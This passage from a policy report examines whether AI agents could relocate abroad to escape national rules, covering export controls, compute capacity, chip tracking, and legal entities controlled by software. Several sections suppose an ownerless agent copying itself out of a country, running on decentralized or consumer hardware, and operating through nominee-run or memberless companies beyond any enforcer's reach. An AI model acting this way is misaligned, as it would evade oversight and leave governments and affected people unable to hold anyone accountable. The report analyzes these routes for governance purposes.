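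On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, and the official in charge of export controls told his staff not to enforce it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. The law firm Pillsbury notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the GAO that November to decide the announcement's legal status. Pillsbury says companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance because the department had announced a repeal without completing it.

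### China's draft controls

China's proposed controls are newer and would cover agents as well as models. *Announcement No. 48* (2026), issued on 16 October by the ministries of commerce and of science and technology, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list since.

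China's commerce ministry (2026) explained that the draft's main test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad would be exporting it and would need a licence, which it would get automatically in lower-risk cases, such as when it uses its own cloud servers. A company that keeps the model in China and sells foreigners access through a website or app would not be exporting it, so it would not need a licence.

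Rong (2026) reports in *No Escape Now: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* that the draft would restrict a model if it was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. The draft would also restrict models trained on data that China classes as important to the state, and training on the most sensitive class would lead to a ban. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

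Agents have their own thresholds, and Rong reports three. The first covers technology for breaking a job into a chain of at least 20 smaller tasks, if it divides the job correctly at least 80% of the time and completes at least 90% of the tasks. The second covers agents that can work with at least 200 outside tools and choose the right one at least 90% of the time. The third covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together. Closing a company's yearly accounts can easily take more than 20 steps, so these thresholds could plausibly apply to a good bookkeeping agent from a Chinese developer.

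The exemption for published technology removes much of the effect on open-weight models. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that the draft leaves out models already released openly, and that future open releases would receive licences automatically. Rong therefore expects no real restriction on the open versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 or Qwen 3.8-Max. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the size limit, but it would not qualify for the exemption because its weights are closed.

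Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control. This has not stopped open releases so far. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported in *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026) that the labs DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) says that people abroad were using DeepSeek's models well before this. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared.

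China has been much stricter about who may own an agent company. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong recounts that Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026. In August, Manus said it had ended the arrangement and would continue as an independent company.

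The Manus case shows that a government can block a company's sale even after the company has moved its staff and headquarters abroad. Manus is an ordinary firm that sells agents, so its case doesn't show what would happen to a firm run by agents, but owners who hope to sell such a firm would have to consider the same risk.

Export controls of this kind depend on finding an exporter to punish. A file sent over the internet does not go through customs, so a government relies largely on companies' fear of the penalties. That fear could deter the agent-run firm, but if an ownerless agent copied itself out of China, officials might find nobody to penalize except the company that had hosted it. An agent built on an open-weight model could even obey every export rule and use weights that were already abroad, as long as it could find a machine there to run them.

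## Where the agent runs: data centers, chips and energy

An agent that needs a single server abroad can usually rent one within minutes. Cloud companies rent out servers by the hour and let customers choose a region, which is a group of connected data centers near a city. If the agent-run bookkeeping firm rented a server in Singapore, it would move its workload (the computing its agents need) to a data center that someone else has already built.

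Building new capacity takes much longer. Getting electricity and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), even though the country is among the world's fastest at supplying power to new sites. Permits, environmental reviews and shortages of equipment and skilled builders can add delays. Once the chips arrive, installing them and getting them running can take weeks or months more, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

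Even the fastest builders need months. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an empty factory and generating some of its own power. Brookings considers on-site power plants one of the more promising ways to avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they need gas and turbines, which are also hard to get.

The argument's second premise, that suitable hardware is available abroad, is easy to satisfy for a small business. The bookkeeping firm may not need any AI chips of its own. If it uses a closed model, the developer supplies the chips and the firm only needs to rent an ordinary server for its running state. Epoch AI points out that the large cloud companies also run open-weight models and sell access to them, so the firm can use those in the same way. The firm would have to run the model on a machine it controls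 to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

### One server or a thousand

At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model from the earlier transfer example needs a terabyte of chip memory, plus room for whatever the agents are reading. Researchers often measure capacity in units of Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips. It draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Its 640 gigabytes of chip memory can hold this model only if the weights are first compressed to about half a byte per parameter. Later eight-chip servers have between 1.1 and 2.3 terabytes each, enough to hold the whole model at one byte per parameter, and draw roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts.

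The number of agents that one server can support depends on how much they read and write, and how quickly they must answer. The table assumes 100 agents per server at once, which would probably be plenty for a firm with a few hundred clients. It also assumes that a chip costs $40,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent. These prices are rough, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* says only that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The last column describes a much larger business, with 100,000 agents working at once.

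| | One server | 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at once | 100 | 100,000 |
| Chips | 8 | 8,000 |
| Power for the servers | 10–15 kilowatts | 10–15 megawatts |
| Power including cooling and other overheads | 14–21 kilowatts | 14–21 megawatts |
| Price of the chips | $320,000 | $320 million |
| Rent | $24 an hour | $24,000 an hour |

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* uses a global average from the International Energy Agency for data center overhead. For every kilowatt that its servers use, an average data center uses another 0.41 kilowatts, mostly for cooling. The largest cloud companies' data centers use only 0.14, while those that ordinary companies run for themselves use 0.92.

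The results depend heavily on the number of agents per server. At 20 agents per server, the larger business would need 5,000 servers drawing 50 to 75 megawatts before cooling. At 500, it would need 200 servers drawing 2 to 3 megawatts.

Almost any country can power one such server, which with its cooling uses about as much electricity as fifteen American homes. Finding a suitable building may be harder. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that even the H100 server is hard to accommodate in older data centers, so whoever installs one may first have to upgrade the power supply and cooling.

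A thousand servers running day and night would use as much electricity as about 15,000 American homes. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* reports that evaporative cooling in hot climates takes 1.8 to 3 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour the servers use. At that rate, cooling servers that draw 12.5 megawatts would take enough water to fill an Olympic swimming pool every three to five days.

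Electricity is a small part of the cost. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, powering the thousand servers for a year would cost about $15 million, compared with $210 million to rent them. Inference Magazine's essay predicts that AI firms will choose locations partly by electricity price, but on these figures the availability of chips and a grid connection would usually matter more.

At $24 an hour, a server for 100 agents costs 24 cents per agent. *Cloud Walls*, from the investor publication Delphi Digital, estimates that a local national cloud costs 20% to 30% more than a global one, which would raise the hourly cost per agent to 31 cents at most. The signature rule would cost the bookkeeping firm far more than that, so the firm could easily afford a more expensive host if moving the servers were enough to escape the rule.

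### Which countries have the chips

Most AI compute is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world had computing power equal to 15 million H100 chips in January 2026. If 18% of that was outside the United States and China, the other countries had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The larger business would need 16,000, or about 0.6% of that amount, if each of its 8,000 chips did twice the work of an H100. The stock has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

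These chips are in a small number of countries. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examined nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. It counted 132 cloud regions with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The European Union had 27 of them, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

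*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier census by the same researchers (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins), places a country in the Compute North if its public clouds have chips suitable for training advanced models. Countries in the Compute South have chips better suited to running models than to training them, and those in the Compute Desert have no AI chips in public clouds. In the 2025 census, 24 countries could support training and nine could only run models. Since an agent only has to run a model, all 33 might be able to host one.

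More than 150 countries are in the Compute Desert, but some of them have AI chips. The censuses left out private data centers and smaller cloud companies, and a business could import a server. Still, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says the usual choice in most countries is between running a limited model on a conventional server and sending data to a foreign provider. According to the World Bank, the United States has 20,000 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical low-income country.

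Nobody publishes how much AI capacity is free in each country. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would disclose it. Some said that certain regions have so few chips that only a limited number of customers can use them. Epoch AI reports that demand for chips continues to exceed supply, so a new customer may have to wait or outbid someone else.

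The larger business could probably find a thousand servers easily in the United States or China. It could probably also find them in many of the other 22 countries with training chips, given some notice and perhaps several suppliers. Elsewhere, it would usually have to build the capacity itself. At this scale, the business has fewer possible locations than an ordinary firm that wants to hire 100,000 clerks, since every large country has clerks. A firm that replaced its staff with agents would no longer need local workers, but it would depend more on scarce machines.

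The number of possible hosts is growing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks projects in which governments try to secure their own AI capacity. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counted more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, but more than 80% of the money was for projects in the Middle East and East Asia. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, a 2026 study of where leading firms plan to build, forecasts that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region will hold over 90% of those firms' capacity and that this concentration will strain local power systems.

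### Three governments and one building

Suppose the bookkeeping firm rents its server in Singapore from an American cloud company. Singapore can inspect the building or cut off its power, the United States can give orders to the cloud company, and the country whose residents' records are on the server can claim authority over those records.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often foreign companies run a country's data centers. The team, which included researchers from the American think tank RAND, asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries. They then checked the results by hand and searched further where the tool found nothing clear. They identified 775 existing or planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. Their search ended in the third quarter of 2024.

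For each project, the team looked for the operator, meaning the company that ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. Few projects disclosed their computing power, so the team used the amount invested as a substitute.

| Home country of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
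| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects made up about half of the total value. Twenty-six countries had investments with American operators but none with Chinese operators, and eight had the reverse.

Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the rest, the United States could claim authority over about 76% of the total. For AI data centers, the same calculation gives 80%. Epoch AI's more recent figures suggest a similar share of AI compute, about 82%, if 72% is in the United States and American companies run 56% of the 18% that is outside both the United States and China.

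These are rough estimates. The team could not identify the operator for more than a third of the investment, and some of the projects may never open. They also expect they missed many Chinese data centers, because China publishes little about them. Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power, because land and labour cost more in some countries than in others.

Other evidence suggests that American companies own or run a large share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud regions in the 2025 census, Chinese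 companies 39 and European companies six.

An agent that moves from an American company's servers in Virginia to the same company's servers in Brazil is therefore still within the reach of the United States. Smaller countries have less of this power because they rarely have their own cloud companies with data centers abroad. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control over compute, which depend on where the data centers are, which country's companies own them and which country's companies supply the chips. A government may have one kind of control but lack the other two.

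Richardson and colleagues write that whether such a claim gives a government actual control of a data center depends on the government's enforcement power, the operator's cooperation and international agreements. They expect the United States would often have to negotiate with the host country before using its authority over an operator.

An operator can do a good deal if a government persuades or compels it to help. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud companies keep records of their customers, verify what those customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. They argue that a cloud company can probably tell from billing and technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running an existing one, and how much compute the customer uses. To learn much more, the company would need access to the customer's code and data.

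A cloud company could therefore close the bookkeeping firm's account if a government named the firm. It probably couldn't discover on its own that one of its servers was doing accounts without a licensed accountant's signature. The proposal also focuses on the most powerful AI systems, and its proponents have in mind customers who spend at least tens of millions of dollars on a workload. They warn that AI work would move to more lenient countries unless many governments adopted the scheme.

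### Who makes the chips and who may buy them

The supply of AI chips depends on even fewer companies than the supply of data centers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe Nvidia, an American company, as the leading designer of these chips and Taiwan's TSMC as the dominant manufacturer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project that disclosed its chips. China's main alternative is Huawei, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

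This concentration lets the United States restrict who can buy the chips, wherever they are made. It has barred sales of the H100 to China since the chip's launch. It allows some sales of the newer H200 case by case, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

Congress may soon tighten these controls. In July 2026, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three bills that could become part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense law:

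- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The MATCH Act concerns the equipment for making chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require exporters to make sure that someone can check where their chips are.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding the chip measures to the defense law. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of 4 December, the measures were not law and Congress had not published the package's final text.

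The Chip Security Act offers several ways to check a chip's location, including inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In the last method, a computer at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Neither the message nor the reply can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several such computers can narrow the area further. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy.

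Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have already demonstrated this method on H100 chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

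Even if the bill passes, it may take a while to have much effect. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also lets the department choose periodic inspections as the only check, which might give a smuggler time to move chips back before the inspectors arrive. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a passage saying the law does not require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. A location check could therefore reveal that someone had moved a chip, but the chip would keep working.

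Many chips get past existing export controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. The larger business in the example would need about 2% of that number.

These measures do little to stop an agent from leaving a country. A location check shows where a chip is, but it doesn't identify the agent using it. If the bookkeeping firm rents time on a chip that Nvidia legally sold to a company in Malaysia, the check will find the chip where it should be. Chip controls have more effect on which countries can host agents on a large scale. A government that wanted to attract agents trying to avoid American rules would have to build its data centers mostly with chips that the United States can stop it from buying.

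### The risks of a permissive host

Some governments compete to attract data centers by offering cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have been especially successful, partly because they can also invest heavily in AI companies with their own money. The rules and prices there might appeal to an agent-run business.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data center facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings. The strikes also interrupted the buildings' power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Iranian state media said that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had attacked the site in Bahrain for supporting American military and intelligence operations. The site's other customers faced the same danger, whatever their business.

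Data centers are hard to hide, and an attacker can disable one by hitting only its cooling systems, transformers or generators. Brookings notes that owners can reinforce buildings or put them underground, but this is expensive and may not protect them from repeated drone attacks. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably would not derail data center construction worldwide, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

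A small business like the bookkeeping firm could protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping a copy of its running state in a second country and restarting there within hours of an attack. The larger business could save its files just as easily, but it would also need another thousand servers, probably at the same time as every other customer the attack had displaced was looking for them.

AI infrastructure can also give the host government leverage. Brookings warns that countries with a lot of American AI infrastructure could use it to pressure the United States during a dispute, because moving it would be so expensive. A private owner would be in a similar position. If the larger business built its own $320 million cluster in a country with lenient rules, and the country then changed them, the business would have to accept the new rules, sell the cluster or try to ship the chips out. A business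 that rents can leave much more easily, but only if someone else has servers available.

### Doing without large data centers

These limits would matter less if agents could run on smaller or more widely available hardware, and to some extent they already can. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. Millions of people own such cards, and no government could easily track them all. A model of this size is much less capable than the largest ones, but it might manage routine work such as reading invoices and sorting payments. A small bookkeeping business could then run almost anywhere with electricity and an internet connection, though a firm that needs the best models would gain very little.

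Larger models can also run on expensive consumer machines. Apple has sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, so two of them could hold the trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter. They would be much slower than an eight-chip server and could probably support only a few agents at once. That might be enough for an ownerless agent trying to keep one copy of itself running, but not for a large business.

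The same number of chips can also do more work each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to November 2026, while its raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6, so agents could do about 1.8 times as much work with the same computing power. If this continued, the larger business could do the same work a year later with a little over half the computing power.

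In practice, a more efficient agent might be given harder work. According to Brookings, the International Energy Agency attributes much of the recent growth in AI's energy use to agents and to models that reason at length, both of which need more computing for each task. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that because of these developments AI needed "easily 100 times more" computation than people had expected a year earlier. Huang sells chips and has an interest in saying so, but the energy data suggest that demand has grown too. Efficiency makes a particular kind of agent easier to host, but a business that has to keep up with its rivals may need as many chips as before.

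For now, data centers in orbit do little to reduce an agent's dependence on data centers and governments on the ground. Some companies want to build them because solar power is plentiful there and no neighbours would object. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite in November 2025 carrying one H100 chip, far less than the trillion-parameter model needs. A full server would require large solar panels and radiators that would be hard to repair. Satellites are also subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space.

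Spreading the work over many ordinary data centers is much more practical. The larger business doesn't need to keep its thousand servers together, because each can hold a complete copy of the model and serve its own 100 agents. It could rent 20 servers in each of 50 data centers, and each group of 20 would need at most about half a megawatt. One failed grid connection, one drone strike or one government could then stop only a small part of its work, unless many of the data centers had the same operator.

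Splitting one copy of a model between distant sites works less well, because a model writes one token at a time and the calculation for each token has to pass through every part of the model in order. Suppose four sites each hold a quarter of the model, and a signal takes 50 milliseconds to travel from each site to the next. Each token then takes at least 200 milliseconds, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes more than three minutes. That is too slow for a conversation, though it might be acceptable for preparing yearly accounts.

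Delphi Digital describes three existing networks, Akash, Aethir and Render, that use cryptocurrency technology to rent out spare chips from suppliers in 90 or more countries. They could suit an ownerless agent, which has cryptocurrency and may have no other way to pay. But the machines' owners would be strangers, who might read the agent's memory, copy its access keys or switch it off. The larger and more reliable cloud companies usually expect a name and a bank card, which an ownerless agent may be unable to provide.

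## Whether an agent needs a human or corporate owner

When a cloud company asks for a name and a bank card, it wants its customer to be a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can hold rights and duties under the law. Companies, partnerships and trusts qualify, but software does not. LoPucki points out that the law treats an algorithm as property, so an agent cannot sign a binding lease. This is a problem for the argument's third premise, that an agent either can own property and make contracts abroad or needs no owner.

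Legal personality lets a business own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. The bookkeeping firm owns the fees in its bank account, has contracts with its clients and its server host, and can take a client to court over an unpaid bill. A client can sue the firm if a mistake in the accounts leads to a tax penalty. Being open to lawsuits helps the firm attract clients, since few would hand their accounts to a business they couldn't sue.

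LoPucki writes that an algorithm without a company could not lease property, open a bank account, go to court or buy things from ordinary shops. It might invent a human identity, but that would be fraud, and anyone who looked into the invented person could discover it. Forming a company is legal and cheap. When LoPucki wrote in 2018, Arizona charged $50 to form one, and Delaware would do it within an hour for $1,000.

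To do ordinary business, an agent therefore has to act through a person or a company. When the agent-run firm rents its server in Singapore, the contract is between the host and the firm, whose registration and two shareholders are in the capital. Even a company that exists only on paper has an address somewhere. American states, for example, require an outside company that does business there to name a local representative to receive court papers.

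### A company with no members

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already let software control a legal person. His method relies on the limited liability company, whose owners, called members, set most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. A founder would write an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the software decides, and then withdraw as a member. The software would still be property, but it could exercise the company's rights, and no human would have the right to overrule it.

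Bayern relied on New York's LLC law and on a model law that other states can adopt. LoPucki doubts that either allows a company to go on without members, and cites Matthew Scherer, who argued in 2017 that such a company could exist only briefly under both. But Bayern had already described a version in 2015 that avoids this problem by using two companies:

1. A person sets up two LLCs with identical operating agreements, which put the software in control.
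2. The person makes each company a member of the other.
3. The person withdraws from both.

Each company still has one member, so the rules for companies without members never apply. LoPucki thinks this would probably work in all or nearly all American states, because their laws require an LLC to have a member but allow that member to be another company.

Bayern thought AI agents could not control corporations because corporations need a board of human directors. LoPucki tested this by forming a Delaware corporation whose charter said an LLC would manage it instead of a board. The state granted the charter. Its approval is useful evidence, along with the wording of the law and the views of other scholars, but it is weaker than a court ruling because a registrar can accept a company's papers without deciding how a judge should treat the company in a dispute.

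Such a company would have more trouble raising money from the public. Investors in listed companies expect well-known people on the board, and American law requires anyone who controls more than 5% of the shares to disclose it. LoPucki concludes that software could control a listed company secretly only by committing securities fraud. These obstacles would not stop a small bookkeeping business, which has no need to list its shares.

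Bayern sees few downsides to companies that only software controls, because software can already do nearly everything a company can if one willing human or company acts for it. LoPucki replies that having a human in control makes a difference to everyone else, because a government can threaten to jail that person, friends and colleagues can apply pressure, and most people have some limit to what they will do. None of these restraints would apply to a company that only software controls, so LoPucki expects such companies to be most successful in crime.

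Both could be right. As Bayern argues, an agent gains few new abilities by losing its human collaborator, but the government loses someone to punish. Bayern's point may matter more for the agent's mobility. If a single collaborator is enough, an agent needs only one person, anywhere, who is willing to sign its contracts, and can do without a company that has no members.

The founder might not escape either. LoPucki expects that some founders would use these companies to avoid liability for what their software did later, and that prosecutors might struggle to prove the founder intended a particular crime. Prosecutors might still be able to bring a lesser charge for launching the software recklessly. If someone in the capital launched a bookkeeping agent this way to avoid the signature rule, the regulator would have someone to investigate if it could identify the founder.

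### Human officers and nominees

The eight non-US jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey are generally less welcoming to companies of this kind. All eight require a company to have members or shareholders from the day it forms, though these can be other companies. Five (China, Germany, India, Japan and Switzerland) also require a company that controls another company to appoint humans to act for it. The table gives each jurisdiction's rules, as they stood when LoPucki wrote, for the type of company that would best suit software.

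| Type of company | Humans it must have | Who receives the owners' names |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | None | Nobody |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company | None | The public |
| British company | One director | The public |
| Chinese LLC | One director and one supervisor | The government, for the founders |
| German GmbH | One director | The public |
| Japanese LLC | One representative | The government |
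| Indian limited liability partnership | Two designated partners | The government |
| Swiss LLC | One managing director | The public |

LoPucki does not count Britain among the five, because other companies can also sit on a British board and outvote its one human director.

LoPucki finds that in most of the eight places, the humans these rules require need no power over the business. The exceptions are Switzerland, where the managing directors have duties that the owners can't take away, and China, where the supervisor serves for three years and can check the company's finances. In India, the designated partners mostly have to file documents, but they are personally liable for the partnership's penalties if it breaks the law on partnerships, so the government has someone to fine.

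There is also a large market in nominee directors, who lend their names to companies and follow instructions. LoPucki found sample contracts that require nominees to act only on written instructions and to resign within seven days if asked. In the records of four tax havens, two people were each listed as director of more than 4,000 companies, so someone in that position working 2,000 hours a year could spend, on average, less than half an hour on each company.

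Directors almost everywhere have a legal duty to act in their company's interests, so a nominee who blindly obeys the owner is often breaking the law. LoPucki thinks the duty has little effect in practice. But a nominee who found out that the owner was software might refuse an instruction or tell the authorities, which LoPucki accepts is a weakness of the arrangement. A nominee who could go to prison for the agent's conduct would have a strong reason to ask questions first.

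Where the human lives matters more to an enforcer than whether there is one. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives there, so if the bookkeeping business set up a Singapore company to go with its Singapore server, the authorities there would have a resident to summon. According to LoPucki, most countries let all the nominees live anywhere in the world, and many nominees choose to live in tax havens. The regulator in the bookkeeping country might then find a person's name on the register but have nobody it could question.

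### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina may become the first of these countries to include AI-run companies in its company law. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace a 1972 law. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a new kind of company run by AI agents or robots. The company could sign contracts and hold assets, and would not need human shareholders.

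Article 14 of the bill would require what it calls automated companies to declare in their founding charters that they are automated and to include the word "Automatizada" in their names. They would also have to pay, out of their own assets, for harm that their AI agents cause.

Articles 258 to 265 create a second form, based on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. A DAO keeps its rules and records in software on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and its members usually hold digital tokens that represent their stakes. This is the most autonomous form in the bill, but in some ways it depends on humans more than an ordinary Cayman company does:

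- Its administrators must be human, and the public register must record their appointment and departure.
- Its founding document must name a promoter, the person who sets the company up.
- Only people whose identity it has already checked may acquire or transfer a stake in it. If someone changes the software so that it no longer identifies members, the company has to dissolve.
- If it has to register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, one of its representatives must take responsibility for compliance.

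Stanciuc, drawing on legal analyses of the draft, adds that a human representative must act for the company wherever the law requires a person's signature, and that the promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. This liability covers only what the promoter does to set the company up, and the promoter is free of it once the company has properly registered. If a bookkeeping DAO ruined a client's accounts five years later, the client could claim against the company's own assets but not against the promoter. The client could also claim against the administrators if they had acted with intent, abused their powers or broken the law.

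Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for the bill, defended it before a Senate committee on 24 June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes him as saying there is no reason to think such companies would be less safe. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, lists objections about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. The debate then stalled until the governing party revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

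Some of the opposition to the bill has little to do with AI. The Corrientes provincial senate's *Resolución Nº 14* defends provincial powers against several of the bill's articles, including the one creating a national register of companies.

On 20 August the government conceded the central point. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, the governing party's Senate leader, announced a change that would require a responsible person behind every automated company. El Día concludes that this rules out a company with no human involvement. The bill was still in committee then, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its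 title.

Bullrich spoke of human responsibility, but also said the management body should include at least a legal person competent to control the automated systems, and a legal person can be a company. If the final text of the change accepts any company in this role, an automated company in Argentina could appoint a foreign one that has no human in charge, and an Argentine court would have nobody to summon. The text could prevent this by requiring any chain of appointed companies to end with a human, preferably one who lives in Argentina.

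Even the original bill would have done little to help a bookkeeping agent escape the signature rule. It could have given the agent a company that other countries might recognise, and with it a bank account and the right to sue. But as with any change in the place of incorporation, the company would still have had to follow the law of the country with the signature rule when it served clients there.

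A 2026 proposal in Delaware would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Because so many businesses are legally based in Delaware, a new form of company there could spread faster than one in Argentina. But if LoPucki reads existing Delaware law correctly, software can already run a company in the state without a special form. The new form would then matter mainly for the conditions attached to it, such as a named human, minimum capital or insurance. Founders who thought those conditions too strict could still choose an ordinary LLC, unless Delaware also barred software from running one.

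### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who wrote *How to Count AIs*, propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that humans would own and AIs would run. They describe it in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. To form an A-corp, the founders would have to disclose its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own it behind any intermediate companies, and a public record would show every change of ownership. The A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

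The government would issue each A-corp a digital key, a secret code that would let its agents prove they belonged to it and use its assets. If the bookkeeping business were an A-corp, its main agent would hold the key and could let a cheaper model read invoices without letting it make payments. If that model made costly mistakes, a court could take compensation from the A-corp's assets.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect this threat to influence the agents themselves. An agent needs resources, above all compute, to pursue any goal, and it will have fewer if a court seizes the A-corp's assets. The agent that holds the key therefore has a reason to give other agents only narrow permissions and to watch what they do. A-corps whose agents work against each other will tend to run out of money and close, so the survivors should be the ones whose agents share stable goals. This prediction depends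 on agents planning far enough ahead for the loss of assets to matter to them.

The proposal needs some new law, including a public digital register, checks on customers' identities, and compulsory registration in high-stakes fields such as finance and health care. In other fields, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect customers to demand registration, because they will want to know that an agent has permission to deal with them and that its company can pay. This seems plausible for bookkeeping, where a client trusts the business with its money and tax returns, but less so for customers who want something illegal or care only about the price.

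They criticise Argentina's bill for leaving most of this out. They think an automated company should pay for the harm its agents cause, but that this won't help a victim who can't tell which company is responsible. They describe Article 14 as "a label, not a leash." The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Using the same reasoning, they reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that it is better for them to do so under registered names with assets that a court can seize.

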